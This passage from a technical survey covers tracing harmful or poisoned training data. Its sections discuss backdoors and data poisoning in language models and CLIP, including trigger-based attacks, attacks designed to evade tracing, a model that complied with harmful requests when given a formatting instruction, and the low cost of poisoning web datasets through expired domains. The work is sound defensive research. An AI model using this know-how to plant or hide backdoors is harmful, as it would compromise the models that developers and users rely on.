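(g(q)ᵀ G⁻¹ g(xᵢ))²

where g is the gradient of the network's summed output and G is the average of g gᵀ over the training set. As in TRAK, the matrix discounts directions that many pictures share. The query and the training picture receive exactly the same noise. Giving each its own random noise lowered the average AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.835 to 0.758, and using the gradient of the loss instead of the output lowered it to 0.757. Such details made more difference than the gap between CLIP and DINO.

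TID repeats its work on the training set for every query, as MUCS does. TIDE avoids this by training a small network on the generator's internal activations to reproduce TID's rankings. It compares vectors of 768 numbers by cosine similarity and needs four to five orders of magnitude less compute per query than TID, so it can trace a picture in less time than the generator takes to make it. In the 2023 test, Stable Diffusion's raw features were worse than DINO's at finding objects. TIDE's results suggest that a generator's activations contain information about influence, but that a plain distance between them doesn't reveal it. However, every new generator or dataset needs its own TIDE embedding.

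### Harmful samples and their look-alikes

For language models, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that includes a search for harmful training samples. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe samples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned several models on the mixture. Each tracing method then ranked the training samples against a separate set of unsafe examples. In the harder version, the training data also contained safe responses to the same kind of request, such as refusals, which developers add to make models safer.

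The results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A random ranking would score about 0.01 at most. Feature similarity is the cosine similarity between the model's representations of two samples.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
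| LESS, a gradient method for choosing fine-tuning data | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

When the data contained no refusals, feature similarity was nearly perfect and beat the dedicated classifiers. But a method can succeed there by detecting the subject, because hardly anything else in the data concerns weapons or abuse. When refusals on the same subjects were included, similarity ranked many of them among the unsafe samples. The classifiers' results barely changed, since they classify the response itself. Feature similarity showed a similar weakness on the conditional backdoor in Qwen3-8B, where it flagged harmless samples with the same trigger at twice the rate expected by chance.

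Gradients didn't avoid this, even though a refusal and a compliant answer should push the parameters in different directions. The scores of LESS and feature similarity both fell by about 41%. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that gradients also reflect surface form. Han and colleagues found that the most influential training texts often shared many words with the query. Akyürek and colleagues found that BM25, a standard search formula that counts matching words, could rival influence methods at finding the source of a fact.

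Jiao and colleagues suspected that such fact-finding tests reward word matching. To stop the wording from revealing the answer, they replaced names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. On Pythia-1B, a small model, cosine similarity of gradients then found 49% of the supporting texts in its first 50 results, compared with 38% for feature similarity and 31% for BM25. On Llama 3.1 8B, gradients and features both found about 63%, and LESS found only 49%, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that attribution methods consistently beat the simpler baselines.

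### Subtracting the subject

When two samples share a subject but train the model to behave in opposite ways, one remedy is to remove the subject before comparing them. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) uses this approach to trace a fault that nobody had deliberately introduced. OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, refused certain harmful requests before one round of training. After that round, it complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

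That round used direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Each training sample contains a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected response, and training makes the model favour the accepted one. The researchers describe each sample by a difference of activations,

dᵢ = a(accepted) − a(rejected)

where a is the average activation of the model as it was before DPO. They describe the fault in the same way, as the activation for the new, harmful response minus the activation for the old refusal, averaged over 150 prompts. They then rank the training samples by the cosine similarity between the two differences.

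Suppose the first feature measures how much a text concerns weapons and the second how far it complies. A compliant answer is (5, 1) and a refusal is (5, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so a plain search hardly distinguishes them. But a sample that rewards compliance has the difference (0, 1), and one that rewards refusal has (0, −1). Their cosine similarities to the fault are 1 and −1, so they rank at opposite ends. In the real data, too, the highest- and lowest-ranked samples had similar prompts, mostly requests for explicit or insulting material, but the accepted response complied in the highest-ranked samples and refused in the lowest-ranked ones.

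The researchers removed the top 30,000 of 378,000 samples, repeated the DPO training, and tested the model on 120 other prompts. The rate of harmful responses fell by 63%, and performance did not drop on tests of mathematics, instruction following or excessive refusal. Keeping the samples but switching their accepted and rejected labels cut the rate by 78%, though performance in mathematics dropped slightly. Many of the original labels therefore seem to have been wrong. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset, and removing the data from the four worst cut the rate by 84%.

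Both rival methods reduced the behaviour less at this size of deletion. One was an adapted version of LESS, and the other used GPT-5-mini to judge how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. Once the researchers had the average difference vector, the similarity ranking cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. But both rivals reduced the behaviour more at the smallest deletion, so someone who wants a short list of the worst samples might choose a different method from someone who can discard 8% of the data.

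This is good counterfactual evidence from a fault that arose by accident. The researchers had no list of the samples that were truly responsible, so they couldn't measure precision, and some of the 30,000 samples may not have been to blame. The method also needs pairs of responses and a copy of the model from before the fault appeared.

### Tracing a concept instead of one answer

Goodfire's vector averages over 150 prompts, so it depends less on the wording of any one of them. Kowal and colleagues apply the same idea to influence functions in a method called Concept Influence. Someone worried about flattery, for example, wants the samples that made the model flatter people, rather than those that resemble one flattering answer. Concept Influence therefore represents the behaviour as a direction v in the model's activations. Influence functions normally start from the gradient of the loss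 on the query, but Concept Influence starts from the gradient of v · a, where a is the model's activation.

They then simplify the calculation in steps. Ignoring the interactions between parameters, and the way different inputs pass through the earlier layers, leaves roughly

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where x is the training prompt, y is the response in the training data and y′ is the response the model would have given before training. This has the same form as Goodfire's comparison. Dropping the second term leaves v · a(x, y), a plain dot product between the sample's features and the direction. A similarity search can thus be a crude approximation of an influence calculation, provided that the query is a well-chosen direction.

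For 1,000 training samples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, about the same as ordinary influence functions. The version with the difference took 142 seconds, and the plain dot product took 57. Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four fine-tuning datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code, that make a model behave badly in general. They removed the highest-ranked samples, retrained Qwen2.5-7B and had another model rate how "evil" its answers were. Concept Influence reduced the rating most on every dataset, and the fast versions matched influence functions in many cases. But half of each dataset was harmful, so a random choice would have been right half the time, and the task was much easier than finding a few dozen bad samples among thousands.

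### Backdoored code completions

In CodeTracer, the system that Gao and colleagues built to trace insecure code completions, similarity only supplies a shortlist for a language model to judge. The language model first writes a structured description of the reported completion and extracts the unsafe snippet. The encoder compares only that snippet, because the explanatory text would distort the match. The malicious part of a file may be just a few lines long, so the system splits each file d into functions d₁, d₂, … and scores it by its best match:

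score(d) = max over i of cos(f(snippet), f(dᵢ))

where f is the encoder. If a file has 20 functions and only one is unsafe, averaging would bury that function among the 19 harmless ones.

Gao and colleagues tested this on ten kinds of backdoor attack, including two designed to evade the tracing, and report consistently high accuracy and few false identifications. But with only 20 poisoned files among about 80,000, even a false positive rate of 0.1% would limit precision to 20%. The rate is also low partly by design. The language model judges only a shortlist of 200 files, so the rate can't exceed 0.25%, however badly the model judges them.

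The shortlist also limits recall, because a poisoned file that the encoder leaves out never reaches the language model. The final judgement is based on what a file contains, not on how it affected the model trained on it, so a file in which a programmer made the same security mistake by accident would match the description just as well.

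## What goes wrong on image datasets of a million pictures or more?

On a very large dataset, poisoned samples can be so rare that even an accurate detector flags mostly clean pictures. A larger dataset also contains more clean pictures that resemble the query. Checking the result by retraining often costs more than an investigator can afford, though computing the distances is seldom an obstacle.

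### Rare poisons

Let p be the share of poison in the data, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Of N pictures, pN are poisons, and the detector flags prN of them. It also flags (1 − p)fN clean pictures. Dividing the flagged poisons by all the flagged pictures gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

ImageNet has 1,281,167 training pictures. Suppose 0.1% of them, about 1,281, are poisons, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags about 1,217 poisons and 12,799 clean pictures, so its precision is about 9% across roughly 14,000 flagged pictures.

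Size alone does not lower precision, because N cancels out. The same detector would also have a precision of 9% on a dataset of 50,000 pictures with 0.1% poison. Large datasets are harder because attackers can succeed by poisoning a smaller share of them. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that attacks on ordinary classifiers generally need to poison 1% to 10% of the data, whereas 0.01% is enough to plant a reliable backdoor in CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions. Poisoning is also cheap, because many web datasets are only lists of links, and an attacker can buy expired domains and put new pictures at the old addresses. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of such a dataset costs about $10, and 0.1% about $10,000.

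ImageNet's 1,000 classes also keep the poisoned share low. An average class holds 0.1% of the pictures, so a clean-label attacker who poisons an entire class still poisons only 0.1% of the dataset.

The table gives the precision for a recall of 95%.

| False positive rate | 1% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.01% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 49% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 49% |

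If the poison is ten times rarer, the false positive rate has to be about ten times lower to keep the same precision. For 90% precision on ImageNet, a detector can flag at most about 135 clean pictures when 0.1% of the pictures are poisoned, and about 14 when 0.01% are. The group search of Shan and colleagues does even better, but it needs a misclassified picture to start from, so an auditor can't use it.

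A person also cannot simply look through the 14,000 flagged pictures and pick out the poisons. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected pictures from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered features but correct labels.

In a traceback, the wrong label can narrow the search. Suppose the 1,281 poisons are all labelled "frog", as are about 1,281 clean pictures. If the investigator searches only the pictures with that label, half the candidates are poisons. With the same recall and false positive rate as before, the trace flags 1,217 poisons and 13 clean pictures, and precision rises from 9% to 99%. The real figure would probably be lower, because clean pictures in the same class are the ones most likely to resemble the poisons. An auditor can't narrow the search this way, and the method doesn't apply to a web dataset of captioned pictures, which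 has no classes.

### More pictures, more look-alikes

Returning a fixed number of neighbours causes another problem, and this one does get worse as the dataset grows. Suppose one clean picture in 10,000 lies closer to the query than any of the poisons. In CIFAR-10, that is five pictures, so a list of the 50 nearest can still include 45 poisons. In ImageNet, it is 128 pictures, which fill the whole list and leave no room for poisons.

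Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) ran into this in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, when they checked whether pictures from public medical benchmarks might have been in AI models' training data. They compared the benchmark pictures with 1.85 million figures from medical papers, a collection that developers commonly use for training. They computed the feature vectors with two public encoders from the SigLIP family, which learn from captioned pictures much as CLIP does.

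To set a threshold for suspiciously close matches, the researchers sampled 5,000 of the figures and measured the distance from each to its nearest neighbour in the collection. They chose the threshold so that only 1% of these distances fell below it, which gave a cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) of 0.018 for one encoder and 0.015 for the other.

In a test called SLAKE, the detector flagged 20 pictures with one encoder or the other. The researchers compared all 20 with their nearest neighbours and found at most one possible duplicate. The other 19 pairs showed the same view of different patients, mostly frontal chest X-rays or CT slices. Some figures were the nearest neighbour of more than one test picture, which would be odd if the matches were copies. Without this inspection, the results would have looked like serious contamination, because the less strict encoder alone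 flagged almost a fifth of the test's pictures.

The threshold was reasonable for an average figure in the collection, but chest X-rays look far more alike than average figures do. A single threshold therefore tends to produce false matches where the feature space is most crowded. The detector flagged none of the 2,000 paintings that Xu and colleagues tested against the same collection, so a control with unrelated pictures would not have revealed the problem.

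The close matches didn't seem to affect the models' answers either. The researchers compared the probability four models gave the correct answers for flagged and unflagged pictures. Two models did slightly better on the flagged pictures and two did slightly worse. A fifth model with no known training on medical questions showed a difference of similar size.

Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, measured crowding more directly, using 1,691 photographs of 306 bronze dwarf statues in Wrocław, Poland. Kargın checked whether each photograph's nearest neighbour among the others showed the same statue, then repeated the search, varying the number of candidate statues from 2 to 306.

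| Encoder | Correct with all 306 statues | Change each time the number of candidates doubles |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 94.4% | −0.7 points |
| DINOv2 | 93.1% | −0.8 points |
| SigLIP 2 | 91.2% | −1.0 points |
| CLIP | 82.9% | −2.1 points |

ImageNet is about 12 doublings larger than a set of 306 candidates. If accuracy kept falling at the same rate per doubling, DINOv2 would drop to about 83% and CLIP to about 58%. This is a rough estimate, because ImageNet is about 4,000 times larger than the largest set tested, and CLIP's accuracy was already falling faster towards the top of the tested range. But it suggests that a good encoder loses accuracy slowly as a dataset grows, and that a weaker one may do adequately in a small test but badly on a large dataset.

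The most frequent individual mix-ups were between near-identical statues, but only about 14% of DINOv2's errors were confusions within a family of similar statues. In many of the other errors, the statue was small and background filled most of the photograph. Removing near-duplicates from a training set would therefore not prevent most false matches.

Kargın also removed all other photographs of the statue being searched for, so that no correct match remained. The search still returned a nearest neighbour, as it always does. With DINOv2, a similarity threshold that accepted 90% of the photographs whose statue was among the candidates also accepted 38% of those whose statue was not. A threshold on the gap in similarity between the best and second-best statues lowered this to 20%. The corresponding mistake in a traceback would be to attribute a behaviour to a sample when the real cause was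 not in the data.

The test measures whether a method can match two photographs of the same object, and a match is correct if both show that object. No model's behaviour depends on either photograph, so the test doesn't measure whether the method can find the training samples that caused a behaviour.

### What the search costs

Storing 768 numbers for each ImageNet picture, at four bytes per number, takes 3.9 GB, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. Comparing one query with every picture requires about a billion multiplications, which take a fraction of a second. An exact search is therefore practical for tracing on ImageNet.

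An audit that compares every pair of pictures in ImageNet needs about 820 billion comparisons, some 650 times as many as for CIFAR-10, although ImageNet has only 26 times as many pictures. A modern GPU can still do this in minutes. LAION-400M has 400 million pictures, which make about 80 quadrillion pairs, and their vectors take up 1.2 TB, so investigators usually have to take shortcuts.

Approximate nearest-neighbour search is the usual shortcut. One common version sorts the vectors into groups in advance and searches only the groups whose centres are closest to the query. With 1,000 groups of equal size on ImageNet, searching the ten closest groups means comparing the query with 1,000 centres and about 12,800 pictures, roughly 90 times fewer comparisons than searching the whole dataset.

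The search can miss a close neighbour on the other side of a boundary between groups. Suppose two groups have centres at 0 and 10 on a line, so the boundary is at 5. A query at 4.9 is in the first group, and a picture at 5.1 is in the second. A search of only the first group misses that picture, which is 0.2 away, and may return one at 4, which is 0.9 away. In hundreds of dimensions, many points lie near some boundary. Searching more groups reduces the misses but takes longer.

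Such misses add to the errors of the trace itself. If the true nearest neighbours include 90% of the poisons and the approximate search misses a random 5% of those neighbours, recall falls to about 86%. But the misses may not be random, because backdoored pictures that sit close together will often share a group, so the search may find nearly all of them or nearly none.

Other shortcuts store each vector with less precision, which can change the order of neighbours whose distances are almost equal. An investigator can correct this by using the compressed vectors to find a few thousand candidates, then ranking those again with the full vectors.

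Checking a trace by retraining the model takes far more computation than producing the trace. Training CLIP once on CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures, took Huang and colleagues about 100 GPU-hours. At that rate, the 35 retrainings that Singla and colleagues used to test each query would take about 3,500 GPU-hours. On a large dataset, an investigator can therefore produce many more traces than anyone can check by retraining.

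### Local density scores

Huang and colleagues used neighbour distances to audit CC3M for backdoors. The full collection has about three million picture-caption pairs, but many links had expired, so they obtained 2.3 million. In the basic attack, they put a small black-and-white patch on 0.01% of the pictures, about 230, and gave those pictures captions about bananas. A CLIP model trained on this data classified every test picture with the patch as a banana.

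Without classes, an auditor can't check whether a picture's label agrees with those of its neighbours. The researchers looked instead for pictures with unusually empty surroundings. Let d(x) be the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 16 in most of the experiments. A large d(x) means that x is isolated, but what counts as large depends on the region, as the chest X-rays showed. The simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF, therefore compares x with its own neighbours:

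SLOF(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x)/d(o), over the k nearest neighbours o of x

An X-ray with d = 0.02 whose neighbours also have d = 0.02 scores 1, as does a street scene with d = 0.3 whose neighbours also have d = 0.3. A picture with d = 0.3 whose neighbours have d = 0.15 scores 2, which makes it more suspicious because its surroundings are emptier than theirs.

A related score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each ratio to the power of the estimated number of dimensions in which the data around o vary. Doubling the radius of a ball in m dimensions multiplies its volume by 2ᵐ. So if m is 5 and the ball around one point needs twice the radius of the ball around another to contain the same number of neighbours, the data around the first point are 32 times as sparse.

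The vectors come from a CLIP model trained on the poisoned data. As with activation clustering, if the model hasn't learned the trigger, its vectors might not separate the poisoned pictures from the others.

The detection method compares each picture with the pictures and captions in a random batch of 2,048 pairs, rather than searching the whole dataset for neighbours. This saves time and may also improve detection. Backdoored pictures can form a tight cluster, so in a search of all 2.3 million pairs, each of the 230 poisons might have 16 others nearby and look ordinary. A batch of 2,048 contains only 0.2 other poisons on average, so a poison's neighbours are nearly always clean pictures or captions.

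At 10% poison, each batch contains about 200 poisons, and SLOF's AUROC fell to 0.63 with k = 16. Increasing k to 256 raised it to almost 1 again, which fits the explanation that poisons in the same batch hide one another. But they don't always do so, because at 5% poison, with about 100 poisons in each batch, the AUROC with k = 16 was still 0.999.

The table shows SLOF's results on CC3M with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The researchers report the AUROC and the false positive rate at 95% recall, and the precision follows from the formula.

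| Attack | Poison in the data | AUROC | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 0.999 | 0.25% | 4% |
| One target picture, no trigger | 0.01% | 1.000 | 0.06% | 14% |
| Faint cartoon over the whole picture | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.03% | 76% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 0.987 | 4.4% | 2% |
| Patch, original captions kept | 0.07% | 0.971 | 11.2% | 0.6% |

The patch and the faint cartoon have almost the same AUROC, but precision is 4% for the patch and 76% for the cartoon. To catch 95% of the patched pictures, an auditor would flag about 220 of them and 5,750 clean pictures. When the attacker put the patch only on pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas, catching 95% of the patched pictures would mean flagging more than 250,000 clean ones.

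The scores still detect backdoors better than methods designed for that purpose. For the patch, Cognitive Distillation, which looks for the smallest part of a picture that preserves the model's output, had an AUROC of 0.972, and a method based on training loss had an AUROC of 0.279. On the larger dataset CC12M, SLOF's AUROC was at least 0.99 for every attack except the one with the original captions, where it was 0.897.

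The encoder's design also matters. With ViT-B/16, a transformer, SLOF's false positive rate on the faint cartoon rose from 0.03% to 63%, while the rate for the plain distance d(x) stayed at 0.07%. Huang and colleagues suggest scanning with a ResNet-50, then training the model the developer wants on the cleaned data.

To test the repair, they deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained CLIP. The attack success rate fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks. It was 9.6% for a trigger that imitates a photo filter and 15% for the attack with several targets. In the patch attack, at most 230 of the 230,000 deleted pairs were poisoned, so at least 99.9% were clean. Deleting them hardly affected the model's accuracy on ImageNet pictures, which went from 17.0% to 16.2% for the patch attack and changed about as little for the others. Because the accuracy was so low to begin with,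 we can't tell whether a much better model would be equally unaffected.

Many of the deleted pairs were probably useless anyway. Some of the highest-scoring pictures were notices that an image was no longer available, still paired with the caption of the missing photograph.

The scan took 15 minutes on four GPUs, compared with 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. The 15 minutes don't include the 100 GPU-hours needed to train the CLIP model that supplies the vectors, or the similar amount needed to train a new model on the cleaned data. For a developer who was going to train on the dataset anyway, the main extra computation is the second training run.

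### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also scanned the original CC3M without adding any poison. Near the top of the list, they noticed many similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of them, about 0.03% of the data, which is more than three times the share that was enough for the patch attack.

They suspected that models trained on the data had learned the cake as a trigger. To test this, they adjusted one of the cake pictures to pull the model's output towards that caption as strongly as possible. Adding the resulting pattern to ImageNet test pictures made their own model choose the cake caption for 92.4% of them. The same procedure reached 98.9% on a public OpenCLIP model trained on CC12M.

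An optimised pattern can often fool a model that has no backdoor, so the researchers repeated the procedure with "a photo of great white shark" as the target caption. Two attempts reached 45.4% and 13.1%. The comparison somewhat favours the cake, because the search for a shark pattern started from random values instead of a picture of the target. Removing the 798 pictures and retraining would have been a more convincing test, but they don't report doing this.

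Random batches may have made this discovery possible. A batch of 2,048 contains fewer than one other cake picture on average. In a search of the whole dataset, each cake picture would have had hundreds of near-copies as neighbours, so its surroundings would probably have looked crowded instead of empty.

### How rarely anyone tests at this size

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading security and AI conferences. More than 73% tested their defence on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. Only about 20% used ImageNet, and about 5% reported how long the defence took to run. The most common shares of poisoned training data were 1% and 5%.

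The reviewers then ran about 15 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using the published default settings. Average accuracy fell sharply as the datasets became harder. On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift worked well. It selects a subset of the training data that it classifies as clean, and it kept the attack success rate at or below 1% with an accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. The other defences left the backdoor working, ruined the model or didn't finish. Several runs reached a time limit of 10 or 24 hours, and others failed after using more than 300 GB of memory.

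Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings may make some defences look less effective than they are. But the smallest share of pictures they poisoned was 0.5%, or about 6,400 in ImageNet, whereas Shan and colleagues had already traced an attack that used about 128.

Work from 2026 has mostly continued to use smaller datasets or larger shares of poison. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average recall above 99.5% and a false positive rate below 2% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, typically with 1% or 5% poison. Its detector approximates each picture's feature vector as a mixture of the vectors of verified clean pictures from the same class, then checks whether the part it can't reproduce is shared by many pictures. At a false positive rate of 2%, precision would be 72% with 5% poison but under 5% with 0.1% poison. The false positive rate on ImageNet might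 be much lower, because the detector only flags pictures in classes it has first identified as suspicious. But it uses 30 verified clean pictures per class by default, which would be 30,000 for ImageNet.

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) tests nine backdoor attacks on CC3M, a dataset of captioned web pictures, with 0.5% of the samples poisoned. That is 50 times the share that Huang and colleagues needed for the patch. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea behind Deep k-NN to captioned pictures by checking captions instead of labels. One of its scores measures how similar a picture's caption is to the captions of the pictures that look most like it. Combining several such scores removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned samples over 19 attack set-ups, along with 5.4% of the clean ones. At those rates, if 0.1% of a dataset were poisoned, only about 2% of the removed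 samples would be poisoned. The method also removed samples from datasets that contained no poison.

*SAGE* (2026) comes closer to the conditions on ImageNet by testing on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes. Bullseye Polytope poisons made up 250 of the pictures, or 0.25%. The table compares the results with those for the same attack on CIFAR-10, where 500 of the 50,000 pictures were poisons. The figures are averages over 20 poisoned datasets.

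| Dataset and method | Pictures removed | Poisons among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, *SAGE* | 847 | 500 | 59% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Deep k-NN | 252 | 65 | 26% | 13% |
| Tiny ImageNet, *SAGE* | 187 | 126 | 67% | 50% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Deep k-NN | 220 | 78 | 35% | 31% |

*SAGE* lost half its recall but kept its precision, because its false positive rate fell from 0.7% to 0.06%. We can't attribute the change to dataset size alone, because the number of classes and the network under attack also changed. The attack was also much weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where it worked in only 30% of trials (six of 20) even without a defence. Removing half the poisons lowered that to 10% (two of 20).

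In the same comparison, Meta-Sift found only about three of the 250 poisons among 1,000 deleted pictures, and the attack then worked in 50% of trials. Abad and colleagues had tested it on backdoors with visible or subtle triggers and larger shares of poison, while *SAGE* tested it on clean-label poisons and used its ranking only to discard the 1,000 most suspicious pictures. A defence that works on a million pictures in one set-up may therefore fail on 100,000 in another.

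If *SAGE* kept its Tiny ImageNet recall and false positive rate on the full ImageNet, with 128 poisons among 1.28 million pictures, it would find about 65 of the poisons and remove about 780 clean pictures. Its precision would fall from 67% to 8%.
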